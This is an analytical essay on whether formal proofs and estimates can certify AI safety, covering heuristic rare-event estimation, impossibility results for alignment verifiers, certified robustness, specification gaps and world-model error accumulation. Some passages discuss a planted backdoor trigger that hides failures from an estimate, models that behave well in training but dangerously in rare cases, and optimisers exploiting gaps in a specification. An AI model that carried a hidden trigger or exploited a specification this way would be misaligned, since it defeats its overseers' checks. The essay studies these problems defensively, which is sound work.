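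The advantage is greater for rare events, which matter most for safety. Sampling N inputs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than 1 in N. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as sampling N inputs. The center hopes that such methods will eventually detect a model that behaves well throughout training but would act dangerously in rare circumstances.

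So far the results depend on random weights. Training can create unusual patterns that the algorithm does not track, and the Alignment Research Center has not yet found a general way to identify them. The center's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers. But even very small trained networks can be difficult. The center's *AlgZoo* describes a model with 432 parameters for which merely matching random sampling would be a "major research breakthrough". The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to encourage outside work on networks with random weights.

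An estimate, unlike a proof, doesn't protect against whatever it overlooks. In the example with 100 errors, an attacker might plant a backdoor whose trigger makes every error negative. The lead then disappears whenever the trigger appears, but the estimated failure rate stays at 0.2% until someone discovers the pattern. The center expects that an explanation will have to develop alongside the network during training, partly to account for backdoors. A small program can also check a proof, so no one has to trust the proof's author, but there is no equivalent for an estimate.

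The theorem by Wu and colleagues does limit how many random networks can have large errors. If the average squared error is ε², at most 1% of networks can have an error above 10ε. But a trained network isn't a random draw, so this limit doesn't apply to it. Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, estimates are acceptable only if they converge on a valid bound as computation increases, and nobody has shown this for heuristic estimates of trained networks in general.

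### An argument that certification is impossible

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that better methods will never provide a full guarantee. Agarwal scores every AI system's alignment on its behaviour over all possible inputs, and calls the system aligned if the score is high enough. A verifier should be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned system) and tractable (its running time grows only polynomially with the number of parameters). Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be all three.

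One theorem, about computation, assumes that the verifier must handle a very broad class of networks. For ReLU networks, it relies on the NP-completeness of verification and the assumption that P ≠ NP. For systems that can run any computer program, it uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can answer a non-trivial question about what programs compute correctly for every program. Agarwal acknowledges that current language models have limited memory and precision, so only the ReLU part applies to them.

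Even that part is narrower than Agarwal's wording, which covers any non-trivial alignment property. Whether a network's output is positive when all its inputs are zero is a non-trivial property, and it can be checked by running the network once. NP-completeness applies to a broad family of properties, some of which are easy to check.

The other theorem assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that behave identically on all of them. A fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs, so it must give both systems the same verdict. It is unsound if it certifies both and incomplete if it rejects both.

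Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range can't distinguish them. A verifier that reads θ can compare it directly with 0.05, which makes it sound, complete and very fast.

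The proof therefore covers only verifiers that see a system's outputs and not its weights, even though Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself. The proof is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to Lipschitz certificates, interval bounds or compact proofs, all of which use the weights. If P = NP, a program could quickly decide the standard properties of ReLU networks by analysing their weights, contrary to Agarwal's claim that the evidence barrier would remain. The computation theorem alone still establishes the overall conclusion for broad classes of ReLU networks if P ≠ NP.

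### Networks that are easy to verify

Completeness is demanding because the verifier must approve every aligned system in the class, while a developer needs a proof for only one. Suppose a neural network controls a heater, and its last step replaces any output above 60 degrees with 60. The network then never requests more than 60 degrees, whatever its input or size. A verifier that approves all controllers with this step and rejects all others is sound and fast. It is incomplete because it rejects some controllers that never request more than 60 degrees even without the step, but their developers can add the step.

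Agarwal's results are consistent with this example, because they show that no fast method can prove every true statement about every network but leave open how much developers can prove about networks they design to make proofs easier. LipNeXt is a much larger example of the same strategy. It also weakens the Alignment Research Center's case against proofs for large networks, because errors can't grow from layer to layer if no layer increases the distance between its inputs. Neither example is close to a proof of alignment, though, since nobody knows how to build a layer that enforces honesty or good intentions.

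Limiting the range of inputs helps when a network has few of them, but it does not remove worst-case hardness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU neurons, then used interval bounds to check whether its output was at least 0.5 throughout a square. The bounds certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area but failed at 64% and above. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the impossibility result.

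A more precise method could settle this case easily. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the network is linear, so its lowest value is at a corner, and an exact answer takes at most 529 small calculations. The property might turn out to be false, since the network was right on only 95% of the points in Agarwal's test grid.

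The 2026 competition also shows how much easier problems can be in practice than in the worst case. One set of 100 problems consisted of networks that encode logical formulas with up to 100 variables, similar to those in the hardness proof. Four programs answered all 100 correctly. NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so it can't determine whether a particular small network is too hard to verify.

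### Do other properties scale better?

The table compares the sizes that different kinds of guarantee have reached. Parameter counts are approximate.

| Guarantee | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in a norm ball around one image (LipNeXt) | 2 billion | Proved for 41% of ImageNet test images at ℓ2 radius 36/255 |
| Correct advice across a region (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 per network | All 186 queries settled |
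| Correct class across a box of sentence summaries | 4,200 per network | All 1,080 queries settled |
| Accuracy over all inputs (largest of four numbers) | 8,300 | 95.3% proved, true value 99.9% |
| Average output of a random network | 330,000 | Estimated, not proved |

Norm-ball certificates have reached by far the largest networks. This comparison is unfair to ACAS Xu, whose networks are small because the task needs nothing bigger. But proofs of other properties also became harder for the same reasons as robustness proofs. Wide regions created more cases to check, and simplifying a network's parts separately produced loose bounds. The scaling record of certified robustness is therefore a warning about these other properties too. The warning is stronger for large networks that nobody designed for proof, because norm-ball robustness is one of the easier properties to prove at scale.

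Developers can avoid the scaling problem by keeping the network that needs a proof small, giving it few inputs, or building the required property into its design. ACAS Xu shows that a small network can do a job where mistakes could kill people. This approach works for a controller that receives five measurements, but not for a robot that has to recognise people from camera images.

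## What a formal specification leaves out

A proof about a neural network covers only the property that someone wrote down, whatever the network's size. A proof that a heater's controller never requests more than 60 degrees doesn't show that 60 degrees is safe. In certified robustness, the written property is that the network's answer stays the same throughout a norm ball. The ball is a substitute for the set of changes that should not matter, which nobody has managed to define. It leaves out many harmless changes, and it can include changes that alter what an image shows.

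### Harmless changes outside the ball

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift of an image is almost invisible to a person but can produce a large ℓp distance. Suppose a 224×224 photograph shows a white wall next to a black doorway, with a full-height vertical edge between them. Shifting it sideways by one pixel turns 224 pixels from white to black, which changes 672 colour values by 1, the full range. The ℓ2 distance is √672, or about 26, more than 180 times the usual radius of 36/255. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. A network could therefore have a certificate for this photograph in either norm and still change its answer when the camera moves slightly.

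A ball large enough to include the shift would also include changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch. The two versions are only 19 apart in ℓ2 distance, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

### Changes of meaning inside the ball

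An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not the true class. Tramèr and colleagues studied invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true class changes but the network's answer stays the same. A certificate that covers such an image guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

One classifier has a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. At that radius, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.6. That is enough to draw new strokes in grey and fade old ones, so a person may see a different digit. On purely black-and-white digits, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white would be perfectly robust at this radius, since 0.4 rounds to 0 and 0.6 rounds to 1. Its output would stay the same even when a person sees a different digit.

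For each of 100 test digits, Tramèr and colleagues used a program to find the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They used that image as a guide to alter the test digit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed in with unaltered ones.

The classifier gave the original label to 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits, so by the usual measure it was very robust. Judged by the labels people gave, its accuracy was 63% on these digits and 12% on the digits edited by hand, and the latter is about what random guessing would achieve. The proof was correct, but the radius was too large for the proven property to be the one its users wanted.

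A radius of 0.4 is larger than the usual 0.3 for MNIST. At 0.3, the program still changed most people's answer for 21% of the digits, and hand editing did so for 26%. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images also stop fitting their labels after attacks at the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They recommend restricting attacks to images that still fit, but this requires a way to identify those images.

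Training for robustness made the networks worse at recognising real changes. At radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose label had changed, while a network trained on attacks of that size agreed with them on none. These percentages come from small sets of images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of radii and found that the more robust networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

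Such networks can still do well on the test set because MNIST's digits are centred and cleaned up, which makes some crude clues unusually reliable. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and this clue remains useful under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. It would presumably help little with handwriting in general.

### The search for a better distance

Choosing a different radius can't solve both problems. If the nearest image of another class is at a distance of 5 from the original image, and a harmless shift of the original is at a distance of 26, any ball around the original that includes the shift also includes the image of another class.

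A perfect distance measure would put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone who had the measure and one labelled example of each class could correctly classify any new image by finding the nearest example, so someone who could write this ideal specification would no longer need the network.

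Researchers have therefore tried approximations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the ℓp norm with LPIPS, a distance that compares how two images activate the neurons of a trained network, with weights fitted to human judgements. But a specification that contains a network can inherit the network's weaknesses. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes a search that moves an image towards a very different one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original small, which produced pairs that look different to people. Another search produced pairs that look alike but are far apart in LPIPS distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse such a metric's ranking of which of two images is more like a third.

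People can judge similarity directly, and *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) made their judgements part of a search for adversarial examples. This works when the search needs only a few rounds, but a proof has to cover far more images than anyone could look at.

Adding requirements to the norm ball helps somewhat. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who could rotate and shift each digit before adding ℓ∞ noise, the networks agreed with people more often. At large radii they still did worse than an undefended network.

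### Harm and its proxies

A safety specification stands in for "no harm" much as a norm ball stands in for "no important change". Dalrymple and colleagues describe harm as a vague concept with disputed borderline cases, and expect that developers will often use a proxy that is easier to define and measure. They warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target.

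An omission from the specification can do similar damage. Suppose the specification for the AI system that plans a town's electricity supply doesn't mention the river that cools the power plant, and the verifier would accept a million plans, 1,000 of which would overheat the river. If the system picked an acceptable plan at random, the risk of overheating would be 0.1%. But if it looks for the cheapest plan, and overheating the river saves money on cooling, it will probably choose one of the 1,000. Similarly, adversarial examples are rare, but a deliberate search finds them.

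As a partial remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. In the electricity example, the planner gains nothing by further reducing the load on a line that is already within its limit. But it still gains by reducing costs, which leads it to overheat the river. Developers can also write conservative specifications that forbid many harmless actions along with the harmful ones, but this makes the system less useful.

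### Dickson's critique

Guaranteed safe AI also depends on a world model, which can be wrong even if the specification is right. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) argues that the gap between model and world rules out strong near-term guarantees against the most serious AI threats.

Dickson's basic objection is that a proof concerns symbols, while harm happens in the physical world. The main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers had used a verification tool called PropCheck. Dickson describes the result as a guarantee that the lander's software would not fail from its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect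 software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

The proof was narrower than Dickson thought. Hupcey and Campbell report in *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars* that the engineers used PropCheck on the design of the navigation unit, whose core is a programmable chip that processes images. During the descent, the unit compared camera pictures with stored images of the landing site. PropCheck checked properties of the design for every legal input, but it could not show that the camera would work or that the stored images were accurate. The article's title therefore greatly overstates what was proved, an example of the overreading that Cullen and colleagues feared.

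Dickson next objects that the worst threats are too complex to model. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because the harm depends on who repeats a chatbot's answer and where, and even a true statement can mislead out of context.

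A perfect model would also need data about its starting point. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. Dickson considers this problem far too large for a footnote. Google researchers took several years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require 1.4 million petabytes.

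Finally, someone who receives a proof about a machine has to know that the proof describes the machine they have. If that machine had a hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect, the proof would still be valid but would not apply to it. Cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular device, but only if the hardware is trustworthy.

### Replies to the critique

In a comment on Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", agreed with most of its specific points but drew different conclusions, because he expects both more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. He later explained, in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that under his proposal for DNA synthesis, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything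 else, so it wouldn't involve predicting biology.

Proving this narrower property doesn't require simulating human bodies, but the board must still judge which sequences are harmful. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the proof will still hold. The reply also doesn't work for the more ambitious example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, where the verifier must bound the risk of harmful use for any given sequence.

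Ammann's main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct if the true value is 20 or 45, and that may be enough for a safety proof. Similarly, she argues, one wouldn't need to simulate a body to show that a virus can't infect people. One could instead check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would err on the side of caution, rejecting some useful gene therapies. But it would not cover every kind of harm. Dickson notes that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA.

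A model can also be too cautious for anything to be proved safe. If a traffic model allows other drivers to do anything, no route is provably safe, because another car could always swerve into the vehicle. Ruling out the swerve makes a proof possible but adds an assumption that may be false. Interval bounds on neural networks are too cautious in a similar way when they include combinations of values that can't occur.

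Another reply, from Agustin_Martinez_Suñe in a comment on Dickson's essay, is that guarantees need not be absolute, since the proposal asks for a bound on the probability of failure. Dickson thinks that even a 1% chance of producing a pathogen would be too high to be of much interest. This is right against a persistent attacker, since 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A much lower bound could still be valuable, and society already accepts such bounds for aircraft.

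Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects world models for being imperfect, because testing also assumes that the future will resemble the tests, but it doesn't show that the explicit assumptions are true. Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach moves the problem instead of solving it, and would rather list possible threats directly.

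Dalrymple and colleagues argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system would need accurate knowledge of the world to carry out complex, dangerous plans. But that knowledge could be stored in the system's weights in a form nobody can audit. They concede that there may be no model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

Ammann agrees with part of Dickson's critique and accepts limits on the approach's scope. She considers it unsuitable for chatbots and better suited to well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. A sceptic commenting on her reply complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when they discuss importance. The complaint is fair when the same guarantee has to support both claims.

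### How modelling errors accumulate

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how an imperfect world model weakens a guarantee. If a verifier has proved that a system stays safe for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, then the system stays safe in the real world for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The proof applies if the model is right at every step. If the model's probability of being right at each step is at least 1 − ε, given that it was right at all earlier steps, then its probability of being right at all n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 0.37. With a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the proof therefore guarantees only about a 37% probability of safety over 1,000 steps.

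| Chance of a modelling error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These are lower bounds, and the true probability of safety may be much higher because many modelling errors do no harm. But the formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors. An average error rate is not enough. If the model is certain to fail at exactly one of 1,000 steps, and each step is equally likely to be the one, the error rate per step is 0.001 but the probability of completing all 1,000 without an error is zero.

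A controller that makes ten decisions a second completes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. Keeping the bound at 99% for a whole day would require an error rate of about 1 in 86 million per step. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. With ε at 0.001, the bound for a ten-step period is 99%, but it falls to 37% over a hundred such periods unless something improves between them.

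Monitoring can provide that improvement by comparing the model's predictions with what actually happens. If a monitor catches 99% of errors in time for a safe backup to take over, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the bound over 1,000 steps rises to 99%. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because this guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model still holds. The sceptic who commented on Ammann's reply favours monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, which would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional.

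For most physical systems, ε has to be estimated from observation. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent steps without an error. Even then, the estimate applies only if later steps resemble the observed ones. A planner that searches for efficient or effective plans may favour situations in which the model predicts better outcomes than would actually occur, so an error rate measured in ordinary use could be far too low.

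### Evidence or illustration

A proof covers only what someone specified. This is a fact about logic, so certified robustness can only illustrate it. It would hold even if researchers could certify every photograph in ImageNet, and Dickson could use the example of a Mars lander to argue for it without mentioning image classifiers. Norm balls would have this limitation whether or not guaranteed safe AI is feasible, so finding it in them shouldn't change anyone's estimate of feasibility.

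Tramèr and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence about how specifications fail in practice. On MNIST, a network trained to satisfy a proxy did worse at the real task than a network with no defence, which logic alone doesn't imply. Researchers also reported high certified accuracy at a radius where a person with an image editor could change the apparent digit 88% of the time. If specialists can overlook such a mismatch in pictures that anyone can inspect, they could overlook one in a model of a power grid or a cell.

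This evidence is limited because the clearest results concern handwritten digits and unusually large radii. We can infer little from it about how large the gaps would be in a specification for a power grid. Engineers would write that specification in terms of voltages and loads, which are much closer to what they want to control than the distance between two images is to what the images show.
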